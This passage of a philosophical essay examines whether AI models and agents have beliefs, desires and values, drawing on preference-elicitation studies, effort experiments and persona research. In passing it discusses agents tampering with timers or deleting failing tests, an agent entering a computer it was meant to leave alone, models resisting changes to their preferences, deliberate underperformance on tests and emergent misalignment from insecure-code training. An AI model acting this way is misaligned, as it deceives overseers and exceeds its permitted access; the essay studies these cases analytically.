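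They then tried to account for all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because the choices were a little erratic, they let each utility vary from one question to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The number in the brackets is then 1, so the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

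No set of utilities could fit someone who reliably chose the parrot over the goldfish, the goldfish over a hamster and the hamster over the parrot. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately for larger models, and probes could recover the utilities from the models' activations.

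Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. They valued situations partly as means, rating a situation higher if it was likely to lead to a good outcome. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

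Mazeika and colleagues also worked out "exchange rates" between human lives. They fitted the utility of N lives in country X to a curve:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose the utility of N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, then one life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some that their developers never intended.

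### What happens when a model can decline to choose?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, it had to favour one country in each pair, and it ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale, it could answer "No preference", and it did so for every pair. Khan and colleagues infer that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask, so the answers don't reveal a stable preference.

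Other tests showed similar effects. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When models compared two versions of a job applicant's cover letter, asking them to give reasons first sometimes shifted their ratings considerably.

Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so GPT-4o may have answered "No preference" because it had learned that this was appropriate, even if it wasn't indifferent. Someone who says she doesn't mind whether she has tea or coffee, but takes tea whenever she has to choose, probably slightly prefers tea. A habit of breaking ties could explain why GPT-4o picks one country when the numbers of lives are equal, but it explains less well why the model would prefer one life to nearly ten.

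Still, a person who wants tea doesn't stop wanting it because the menu has a third option. If a preference disappears when researchers make an irrelevant change to the question, we have less reason to think it would guide the system in other situations. Khan and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against calling these rankings desires than against Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the rankings are coherent.

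### Dividing imaginary money

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred models' preferences from economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Most of the models offered close to half, although a purely selfish player would keep everything. The models tested were mostly fairly small, and anyone can download and run them.

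Cook and colleagues explained this with a standard theory in which people dislike inequality. Suppose a player keeps x dollars out of 10, where x is at least 5. Her utility is

U = x − β × (x − (10 − x)) = (1 − 2β) × x + 10β

where β measures how much she dislikes having more than the other player. If β is below 0.5, each extra dollar raises her utility, so she keeps all 10. If it is above 0.5, each extra dollar lowers her utility, so she keeps only 5. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models disliked inequality more than people typically do in these experiments.

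The models were less generous, however, when the researchers disguised the economic context of the task, for instance by presenting it as a currency exchange. In another task, a model received job offers one at a time and chose whether to accept each one or wait for a better one. The researchers could infer its patience from its decisions, but these fitted a stable set of preferences less well than its decisions in the simpler games.

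The models' written reasoning also showed that they sometimes recognised these experiments. Someone who has studied economics might give half in the dictator game because they know that sharing is the usual result. A model could do the same without caring about the other player.

Cook and colleagues say that language models don't really want anything because they aren't sentient. That follows only if wanting requires feeling, which action-based theories of desire deny. A better reason to doubt that a model wants the money is that it is imaginary, and the model would have no obvious use for it even if it were real.

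### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

Someone can state a preference for something without being motivated to get it. A woman who has just had lunch can rank every dish on a menu for a survey without wanting any of them. According to action-based theories, she wants the soup only if she is disposed to do what she thinks will get her some. Similarly, a model that types "A" in a forced choice has expressed a preference, but it hasn't had the chance to do anything for the sake of the outcome.

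Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave models that chance in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models. The outcomes were government policies and saving the lives of various animals or of people of various nationalities or religions. The utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

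Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two texts against each other without seeing which outcome the sponsor had promised.

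If the models wanted the outcomes they ranked highly, we might expect them to write better when those outcomes were at stake. Over 8,400 pairs, leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. No model reliably wrote better for its preferred outcomes on any task. A larger gap in utility between the outcomes made no difference, and even a promise to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better writing than no promise. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

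The models could have written better. When the researchers added an appeal to make every effort, the text won 76.8 per cent of the time. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the text won 61.2 per cent of the time. When the sponsor promised to fund something plainly harmful, the models wrote worse than they did with no sponsor, and their texts won only 40.5 per cent of the time even after the researchers removed outright refusals.

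Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the chosen outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. One possible reply is that the models wanted the outcomes but didn't believe the sponsor would deliver them. The harmful promises count against this reply because they affected the writing even though they used the same competition. But a model might respond to harmful words whether or not it believes the promise.

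People might also fail this test. A professional translator may prefer famine relief to opera and still translate equally well for either, because she takes pride in her work or has only one way of doing it. Without a comparison with people, we can't tell how much a desire should affect the quality of someone's work. The experiment also left out the most advanced models, which might behave differently.

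On an action-based theory, the best candidate for a desire in this experiment may be an aversion to helping with serious harm. Unlike the fitted ranking, this aversion seems to have affected how well the models did something else.

Other studies have found closer connections between preferences and behaviour. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to choose tasks they rate as more motivating, put more effort into them and perform better on them. But a model may give higher ratings to tasks it can do well, in which case its ratings would predict its performance even if they had nothing to do with wanting. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

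In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether models' preferences predict what they do. The study, for the UK's AI Security Institute, was motivated by the concern that a model might deliberately do badly on a test to serve a goal of its own, which it could do only if its preferences influenced its behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving donation advice is still quite similar to making a hypothetical choice.

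### Preferences and expectations

Behaviour in a game can mislead us about a player's preferences because it also depends on what the player expects. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address this by asking a model for its probabilities, then inferring which preferences best explain its decisions given those probabilities. Similarly, if Ana told us how likely she thought rain was, we could use her decisions about carrying an umbrella to estimate how much she dislikes getting wet.

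In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied three games in which a player's interests can conflict with the group's, for example when players share a limited resource. A model that takes too much may be selfish, or it may have failed to think beyond the next round, so the researchers estimated each player's preferences together with its tendency to plan only one step ahead, repeat itself or choose erratically. They also gave the models 15 established tests of preference, many of which economists use on people.

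Preferences measured by these tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description of a model's play in one game helped predict its play in the others. This is better evidence than a single questionnaire that something carries over between tasks. However, the prompts also told the models to adopt personas, drawn from a set of 24 with different priorities. A model told to care about the environment may keep favouring it across games because the instruction stays the same. We would have to remove the persona to find out whether the model had that preference anyway.

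### How a resident of Smallville wants a party

The models in the effort experiment wrote a text and stopped. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for desire is much stronger when a program keeps a model working towards something over many steps. Their main example, Smallville, ran on GPT-3.5, the old model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Their argument depends on how an agent's memories, goals and plans work together, so it also applies to any later system organised in a similar way.

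A resident's memory file soon became too long to read in full whenever she had to decide something. Park and colleagues therefore had the program score each memory:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program scored each of a resident's memories from 0 to 1 on recency, importance and relevance. Recency fell as time passed in the simulation, the language model rated importance, and relevance depended on how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The program put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt from which the model wrote or revised the resident's plan.

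Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify a resident's beliefs with statements in her file, and her desires with sentences about what she wants. A dispositionalist can say that the resident who organised the Valentine's Day party wanted it, because she did what the information in her file suggested would make it a success and changed her plans to include her guests' ideas. Her goals also helped determine which new observations received attention, and some philosophers think directing attention is part of what desire does.

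For an interpretationist, the party explains why she had so many conversations in one day that otherwise have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also think the residents satisfy a representationalist theory like Fodor's, which requires states that can be true or false, that cause things to happen, and that behave roughly as common sense expects of beliefs and desires. The sentences in the file meet the first two requirements fairly easily, and the party suggests that they meet the third.

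The main exceptions are theories on which desire involves feeling, and theories that define mental states by the detailed workings of human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that a Smallville resident might be too different from us to have desires under the second kind of theory.

The party also illustrates the difference between storing a sentence and having a desire. Park and colleagues found that four invited residents said they were interested in going but made no plan to go, so they had only the verbal part of wanting to attend. When people do this, we often conclude that they didn't much want to go. The sentence about the party therefore supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument because it affected the hostess's plans, not because it was in her file.

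We could test this by replacing that sentence with one about wanting a quiet evening. The new sentence would be functioning as a desire if she stopped inviting people, turned down other invitations and complained to a noisy neighbour, but not if she only said she wanted a quiet evening and carried on as before.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4. Its designers gave it the overall goal of discovering and accomplishing as many different things as possible, but Voyager chose its own intermediate tasks. It stored instructions that worked and reused them as skills, and eventually it could make diamond equipment.

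That partly answers the worry, which they take from Heathwood, that an agent may be disposed to do something without finding it appealing. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it reasons its way to it from its basic goals, rather than acting out of habit or something like an addiction. Voyager's decision to mine for diamonds could meet this condition. But the condition applies only to actions reasoned from basic goals, so it can't show that Voyager found its basic goal, discovery, appealing.

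### How much does supposing a goal help us predict?

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is more cautious about language models that lack this kind of organisation. Goldstein and Levinstein find the models' behaviour in games suggestive, but leave open whether it is stable enough that the best explanation is that the models act to promote goals. We could make this question more precise by measuring how much better we can predict a system's behaviour if we suppose that it has a particular goal.

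Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). We start by choosing a possible goal and giving each result a utility. We then suppose that the system tends to choose actions with higher expected utility:

P(action) = e^(β × utility of action) / (sum of e^(β × utility) over all available actions)

β reflects how strictly the system pursues the goal. When β is 0, the system chooses at random. We find the β that best predicts its behaviour and compare that prediction with random choice.

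Suppose a robot reaches a fork in a corridor. Its charger is equally likely to be on either side, and the robot goes to the correct side nine times out of ten. If we give reaching the charger a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of 0, the best β is about 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct turn. A random prediction gives each turn 0.5. The average improvement is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

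A robot that always found the charger would score 1 bit. One that always turned left would score 0 for this goal, because assuming it wanted the charger would not help predict where it went.

The robot that always turns left would still score 1 bit if we supposed its goal was to be on the left. The score therefore depends on which goals we consider, and we could make almost any regular behaviour look goal-directed by choosing the goal after seeing the behaviour. Naming the goal in advance and varying the circumstances, for instance by moving the charger, helps to prevent this.

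The measure resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but it sets a lower standard than the one that excluded his lectern, because MacDermott and colleagues compare goal-based predictions only with random choice. A thermostat can score well because we can predict when it will turn on the heating by supposing that it "aims" at 20 degrees, even though we could predict this equally well from its wiring. A high score is therefore good evidence of goal-directed activity, but we need a theory of desire to determine whether the system wants anything.

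Tom Everitt and colleagues measured something different in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a goal and asked how fully they used their abilities to pursue it. In tasks with building blocks, for example, a model might have to construct a tall tower after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. The researchers used smaller tasks to estimate the model's relevant abilities, then worked out how well it could do on the whole task. We can express the result as

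(actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

If random choices would earn 10 points and a model capable of earning 30 earns 25, it has gained 15 of the 20 points it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A strong model could earn more points than a weak one and still have a much lower score, because a weak model that does everything it can scores 1.

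Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Each model's result was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged it to try harder had only a moderate effect. Encouragement produced many wins in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, but the two findings are compatible because a text can win a comparison by being only slightly better.

A model with a low result may still want to reach the goal. It may not realise that measuring a block again would help, just as someone who wants to pass an exam may stop revising because she thinks she has done enough. The results are also from early 2025, and developers have since trained models much more heavily for long tasks.

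### Working for hours

As of late 2026, AI agents can work on a single task for many hours. An agent that spends a day making a large program run faster has to recover from failed attempts, keep notes and return to the main task after fixing a smaller problem. Like Anscombe's dog, which scratches at the door and then snuffles round the edges, the agent tries one means after another. On an action-based theory, this behavior is much better evidence of desire than a choice between two sentences.

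Trying different ways to get something is better evidence of desire than trying for a long time. A simple program could send the same request to a broken website for a week, and we could explain this without mentioning a desire. We have more reason to mention one if an agent looks for a copy of the website elsewhere, asks the website's owner for the data and stops once it has what it needs.

A long task also gives an agent more opportunities to pursue something other than what its user intended. If an agent asked to speed up a program can check its progress only with a timer, it might improve the recorded time by making the program faster or by tampering with the timer. To find out which goal it was pursuing, we could let it discover an easy way to change the timer and see whether it does so. We could also remove the timer and see whether it keeps improving the program.

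Language models now control robots too. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, announced in 2025, one model plans a task and another turns the plan and the robot's camera images into movements. If a robot looking for spoons finds one drawer stuck, it can try the next, so we can see what it is trying to get without relying on anything it writes. But if we tell it to wash a cup instead, it may simply change tasks. A body doesn't by itself give a system a lasting goal, though it does give it more ways to pursue one.

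### What does it mean to give an agent a motive?

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, attributed a motive to OpenAI's agents in its report on an incident that July. What must anyone who attributes a motive to an agent accept?

Suppose an AI agent enters a computer it was supposed to leave alone and copies a file. An investigator says it did this to find a password it needed for its task. If she is right, the agent would probably have ignored the file had it already known the password, and tried another computer had the file been empty. Someone who thinks the agent wanted to learn how it was being monitored would expect different behaviour in those situations. The investigator could use the agent's written reasoning as evidence, but she should also check whether its actions fit what it wrote.

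An interpretationist might say from this pattern alone that the agent wanted the password. A representationalist would also expect some internal state to be directing the search. Neither has to say that the agent felt anything, since feeling matters only on theories that make it part of desire. The investigator also hasn't claimed that the agent would want a password tomorrow or that it considered finding one worthwhile, and those claims would need different evidence.

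Agents that carry out long tasks are good evidence that AI systems can pursue assigned goals. On an action-based theory, an agent can want to reach such a goal during the task, even if it never pursues that goal again. A courier, for example, may want to deliver a parcel this afternoon without caring what is inside. But she has a further reason, such as wanting to be paid, which also explains why she delivers other parcels. An agent might likewise have a lasting disposition to do whatever its users ask, which would be a better candidate for a desire that persists across tasks than the goal of any one task.

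The evidence for other persistent preferences is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices were coherent, but mostly for one kind of question. Cook and colleagues found that models' generosity depended on how the researchers described the game. Abels and colleagues found that preferences carried over between games, but their instructions told the models what to care about. Reluctance to do harm may be the most convincing candidate, since it appears both in refusals and in the quality of the models' writing. Developers trained models to avoid harm, but the preference is no less the system's own for that, as the example of the sheepdog showed.

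Researchers could test whether an agent's preference persists by giving it several unrelated tasks that offer a chance to act on the preference but don't mention it. If we thought an agent cared about protecting elephants, we could see whether it chose an elephant charity when a task required a donation, noticed a threat to elephants while planning a road, and took extra trouble over a report that might help them. If it tried to protect elephants only when asked about them, we would have little reason to think it wanted to protect them the rest of the time.

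### Could an agent value what it pursues?

An agent could persistently prefer something without valuing it, because valuing requires something that can endorse or oppose the agent's desires. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's fitted utilities a "value system", but McDermott's warning about wishful names applies here. A model could rank a parrot above a goldfish without judging that parrots are worthwhile.

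One of their experiments bears more directly on whether models value anything. They took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one to the other, and described a future in which that preference had reversed. They then compared the model's ranking of these futures with the size of the change in each. Larger models tended to be less accepting of changes to their stronger preferences. If valuing something is desiring to desire it, as Lewis held, this looks like a step towards valuing.

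However, these choices were again hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues say they don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. Researchers could adapt Zhou and Ackerman's experiment to test whether a model writes better when success would protect one of its preferences from change. Even if it did, Watson would object that a desire to keep a desire is only another desire. We would still need reason to think the model judged the preference worth keeping.

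We could get better evidence from cases where an agent's goal conflicts with something else it might value. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests and could do so by deleting the one that keeps failing. If it leaves the test alone and reports that the program still doesn't work, it may value honesty, or it may be following a rule against deleting tests. To tell these apart, we could give it other dishonest ways to succeed that no rule mentions. We could also show it a report in which an earlier version of itself had cheated, and see whether it criticised and corrected the report even when doing so interfered with its own task.

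The models that wrote worse for harmful sponsors showed a simple version of such a conflict, since they were asked to write as well as possible and did not. They may have considered the harm a reason to hold back, or training may have made their writing worse whenever a prompt contained words like "bioweapon". Researchers could test this by describing an equally harmful project in bland language, so that a model would have to infer what the sponsor intended. They could also use the alarming words to describe a project that prevents the harm. If the quality of the writing depended on what the project would do rather than the words used to describe it, we would have better evidence that the model was judging the outcome.

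## Which part of an AI system would hold the beliefs and desires?

Suppose an investigator is right that an AI agent wanted a password. While the agent was looking for it, the same network may have been doing thousands of unrelated tasks, such as translating recipes, playing a character in a game or helping someone with her tax return. It would be odd to say that the network as a whole wanted the password, so we have to decide what "the agent" refers to.

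We seldom have to ask this about a person, who has one body and one life. But developers can copy a network's weights, run each copy on many texts, tell it to play different characters, and connect it to different memories and tools. There are at least four candidates for what holds a belief:

- **The weights:** the numbers that training produced, which are the same in every conversation.
- **One running conversation:** the network as it processes one particular text.
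- **The trained character:** the helpful assistant that post-training produces, and that appears in many conversations.
- **The whole system:** the model together with the program around it, its stored memories and its tools.

The hardware is a less likely candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that companies often spread one conversation over several servers, sometimes in different states, and that a single chip can process many conversations at once.

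### A flat-earther charters a jet

Suppose a travel company tells its AI agent to play a flat-earther as an April Fools' joke. A customer in Sydney asks what shape the Earth is, and the agent says it is a disc with the North Pole in the middle. She then asks it to charter a jet to Santiago and have a taxi waiting there. On a flat map like that, Sydney and Santiago are more than 25,000 kilometres apart, over twice the real distance. The agent orders the taxi for 13 hours after take-off, which is about right for the distance on a globe.

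In this example, whether the AI believes the Earth is round depends on which part of the system we consider. The weights enable the network to write as either a geographer or a flat-earther. The conversation contains a plain statement that the Earth is flat. The helpful assistant presumably believes the Earth is round and is pretending otherwise. The whole system ordered the taxi as if the Earth were round, but it may have got the flying time from a mapping tool, in which case we can infer little about the network from the order.

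If the agent still ordered the taxi for the right time without the tool, we would have better evidence that the flat-earther was only a performance. Researchers could also look inside the network. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and the models' internal representations of truth stayed largely unchanged even when the performances were convincing. But they also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a direction separating true claims from false ones changed with the character a model had adopted. Whether the network still represents the Earth as round may therefore depend on how deeply it has adopted the character.

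### Does role play need an actor?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating what a chat assistant says as role play. We can then use words such as "believes" and "wants" to predict what the character will do, as we would with a character in a play, without assuming that the system is like a person. This helps explain some strange behaviour, such as when Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business and Claude said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Claude has no body, but the shopkeeper it was playing might have had one.

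Shanahan and colleagues avoid strong claims about what lies behind the character. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) considers the stronger view that there is only role play and no real belief or desire. He objects that role play normally needs an actor. An improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor really intends to portray anger. If nothing behind the flat-earther has beliefs or intentions, it is hard to see why we can predict what he will say by treating him as a person.

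One answer is that the network learned from so much human writing that it can put together a believable character without intending anything. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it. The story usually makes sense even though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison suits base models, which drift between voices and personalities, but works less well for assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. He prefers to credit these assistants with minimal beliefs and desires.

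When the agent plays a flat-earther, the helpful assistant can be the actor, so Shevlin's objection doesn't require a second mind hidden behind the assistant. The assistant is following the travel company's instructions, and it would presumably drop the act if the customer asked whether the jet had enough fuel. There can't be another actor behind every actor, and perhaps nobody is playing the assistant, just as nobody inside a human actor is playing her.

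### The character that training selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters in order to predict text about people, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, called "the Assistant". They distinguish this character from both the language model that simulates it and the product that people use.

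Their account predicts that training a model on a response will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. We can sketch this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose the Assistant has a 0.9 chance of being a helpful programmer and a 0.1 chance of being a malicious one. A helpful programmer puts a security flaw into a piece of code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one does so 50 per cent of the time. After one example of flawed code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is

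(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

If the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would have supplied it, and the chance would have stayed at about 0.1. Experiments have found this pattern. Models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people, but they did not become broadly malicious when the training prompts asked for insecure code.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on belief, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Afterward, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the training made it more likely that the Assistant was someone from the nineteenth century. If so, changing the character changed many apparent beliefs at once, including some unrelated to birds.

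Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs, even if it might be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the language model, because we talk about the beliefs of characters in stories. But we can say that Othello believes his wife is unfaithful without thinking that anybody really has that belief. The Assistant's case is different because what it "believes" can determine which plane a real customer boards. If a novelist spent every day doing whatever one of her characters would do, given his beliefs, we would start to wonder whether those beliefs had become hers.

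Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything other than the Assistant has aims. The language model might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. Or the model might be more like a program that simulates a world but has no aims for it, with the Assistant as a person in that world. In the second case, the model would not be using the Assistant to pursue its own aims, but Shevlin could still say that the Assistant itself has real aims.

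### Quasi-beliefs and conversations

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) separates the question of what we are talking to from the question of whether it really has beliefs. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" that the Earth is round if we can interpret it as believing this on the basis of its behaviour. Someone who thinks real belief requires consciousness, or having something at stake, can agree that an assistant has quasi-beliefs and still ask which part of the system has them.

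*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a 2025 essay on a personal blog, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, would then have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. But ELIZA produced many of its questions by rearranging the user's words and made almost no use of the answers, so supposing that it wanted to know something doesn't help us predict much. The objection works only if "quasi-desire" covers any behaviour that looks like wanting, even if the resemblance lasts only a sentence or two.

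According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers thinks the thing we talk to should be a single system that really processes what we type, lasts through the conversation, and has coherent quasi-beliefs that match the ones it appears to have. The weights don't qualify, since they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A running conversation fits these criteria better, but some products switch models partway through, for instance to send a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a "thread", which continues as long as each model takes over the conversation from the one before.

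Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, use interpretationism to look for the part of the system to which we can attribute a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires. They too reject the weights, and attribute desires to the model as it runs in a particular conversation. On their view, it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it. In the flat-earther case, the agent would want to help the customer and keep up the joke, so we would expect it to abandon the joke when her safety depends on it.

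Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on consciousness, doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the use of similar weights connect one processing step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also links steps by storing information from each token, which the attention mechanism can use later. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 such links available when it predicts a token that follows 100 others. This number doesn't show that the links carry anything like a belief or an intention, but another of their examples is more persuasive. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the new line, its activations represented "rabbit", and this steered the line towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

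If the product had switched models after "His hunger", the new model would have received those two words but not the stored plan. It would have processed the transcript from the beginning and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that two minds would have taken part in the conversation, one after the other. If the same model had instead moved to another server, it would have rebuilt almost exactly the same internal states.

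This is a good reason to think that an unspoken intention belongs to one model's run through the conversation, but a weaker reason to think the same about beliefs, because many of them appear in the transcript. If a customer has said she is allergic to nuts, the next model will read this and probably avoid nuts too. Chalmers's thread may be the better candidate for what holds such a belief.

### Five lines of reasoning about one patient

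Smolin and Wilder, who predicted models' answers from a single degree of belief, also tested whether that belief belongs to the weights or to a particular conversation. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times. In a medical case, for example, a model discussed how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, without being told to settle on a number. Smolin and Wilder then sampled five independent probability estimates from the end of each piece of reasoning.

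If the weights and the patient's profile settled what the model believed, answers that followed the same reasoning should agree no better than answers that followed different reasoning. To measure this, we can calculate

share explained by reasoning = variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

where a branch is one piece of reasoning with the answers that follow it. Suppose there are only two branches for a patient. Answers in one are 0.1 or 0.3, equally often, and answers in the other are 0.3 or 0.5. The branch averages are 0.2 and 0.4, which gives a variance of 0.01 between branches. The variance within each branch is also 0.01, so the reasoning explains half of the total.

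The real figure was also typically about half. In a second test, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder again predicted a model's decisions from its probability judgements, and its judgements from its decisions. Predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when the judgements and decisions followed the same reasoning, but they were still fairly good when the reasoning differed.

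So the weights lead a model to similar views of the same patient each time, and its reasoning in each conversation then leads it to a more specific view. Even that view isn't an exact probability, since the other half of the variation was among answers given after identical reasoning.

The agreement within a branch might come from the text alone. If the reasoning focuses on the patient's age and blood pressure, another reader might also give a high probability. Researchers could check this by giving the same reasoning to a different model. If its answers clustered just as closely around the same values, this would favour Chalmers's thread, because the view would stay the same when the model changed.

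### When the character changes

A character can also change within a conversation. Chalmers gets emails from people who say that a chatbot turned into a remarkable conscious being after long exchanges. He calls this being "Aura". Lu and colleagues (2026) produced a similar change in the model Qwen 3 32B. They tracked it using a direction in the network's activations that separates the helpful assistant from other characters. As the conversation went on, the activations moved away from the assistant end of this direction. When the researchers kept them from moving too far, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

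Beckmann and Butlin then edited the activity the network had stored from its own earlier turns in an Aura conversation, shifting it towards the assistant without changing the words. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The experiment, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that a character lasts partly because of stored activity that doesn't appear in the transcript.

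Some evidence also suggests that preferences belong to the character. Gilg and colleagues (2026), who include Beckmann and Butlin, found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, activation along this direction was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an "evil" character, activation was strong for phishing.

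Beckmann and Butlin think there are three serious views of what happens when the assistant becomes Aura. The same mind may have changed its personality, as Phineas Gage did when an iron rod went through his brain. A new mind may have replaced the old one, but with access from the start to everything the old one had stored. Or Aura may be a single mind that exists wherever the model adopts that character, so a user whose account had been deleted could find her again in a new conversation. This last view implies that Aura can believe contradictory things if two users tell her different stories. Beckmann and Butlin reply that separate branches of one mind might have different beliefs, much as a person has different beliefs at different times.

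The last view also depends on characters being clearly distinct from one another inside the network, and the evidence for this comes from only a few models. Not every role a model plays is distinct in this way. An assistant told to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed much further into the character does not. Like the assistant told to play Voldemort, the travel company's assistant probably still has its own beliefs while playing a flat-earther.

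### What would building a system around the model add?

The claim that a model has no beliefs until somebody builds it into a system that acts means different things depending on which part of the system is supposed to hold the beliefs. Connecting a model to a tool doesn't change its weights. If the weights hold the beliefs, then either they had them already or they acquired them through a change somewhere else, as a woman becomes an aunt when her sister has a child. Anyone who takes the second view would also have to explain how the same weights could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another.

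If beliefs belong to a running conversation, a model that is only stored on a disk has none. But a base model continuing a shopping list is also running, with no tools and perhaps no goals. Defenders of the constitutive claim would still have to show that only running conversations that involve pursuing a goal can include beliefs.

If beliefs belong to the trained character, post-training may matter more than tools, because it shapes the Assistant before anyone gives it a task. A base model has no such favoured character. But Lu and colleagues found that steering base models toward the Assistant made them produce helpful human characters, so pretraining seems to supply some of the material for that character.

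The claim is most plausible if beliefs belong to the whole system. If Park and colleagues had replaced the language model in Smallville but kept the residents' memory files, the hostess might still have known whom she had invited to her party. But on this view the model never comes to believe anything, just as a person's visual cortex doesn't come to believe it is raining when she looks out of the window. Building the system creates a believer that has the model as a part. Someone who thinks the model already had beliefs could accept that the whole system is a believer too, because a system and one of its parts might both have beliefs.

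## By what criteria could we tell when the vocabulary applies?

Once we have settled which part of a system we are asking about, we can apply five criteria suggested by the arguments so far: states that guide action across tasks, correction by evidence the system can seek, goals pursued by varied means, preferences that persist when the prompt changes, and something at stake for the system itself. Different criteria support different words, so we could have good reason to say that a system believes something and no reason to say that it values anything.

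### Testing a nursing robot

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, imagines a robot that helps nurses and keeps a client's pills in a certain drawer. Someone moves the pills while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the old drawer, and it seems natural to say it believes the pills are still there.

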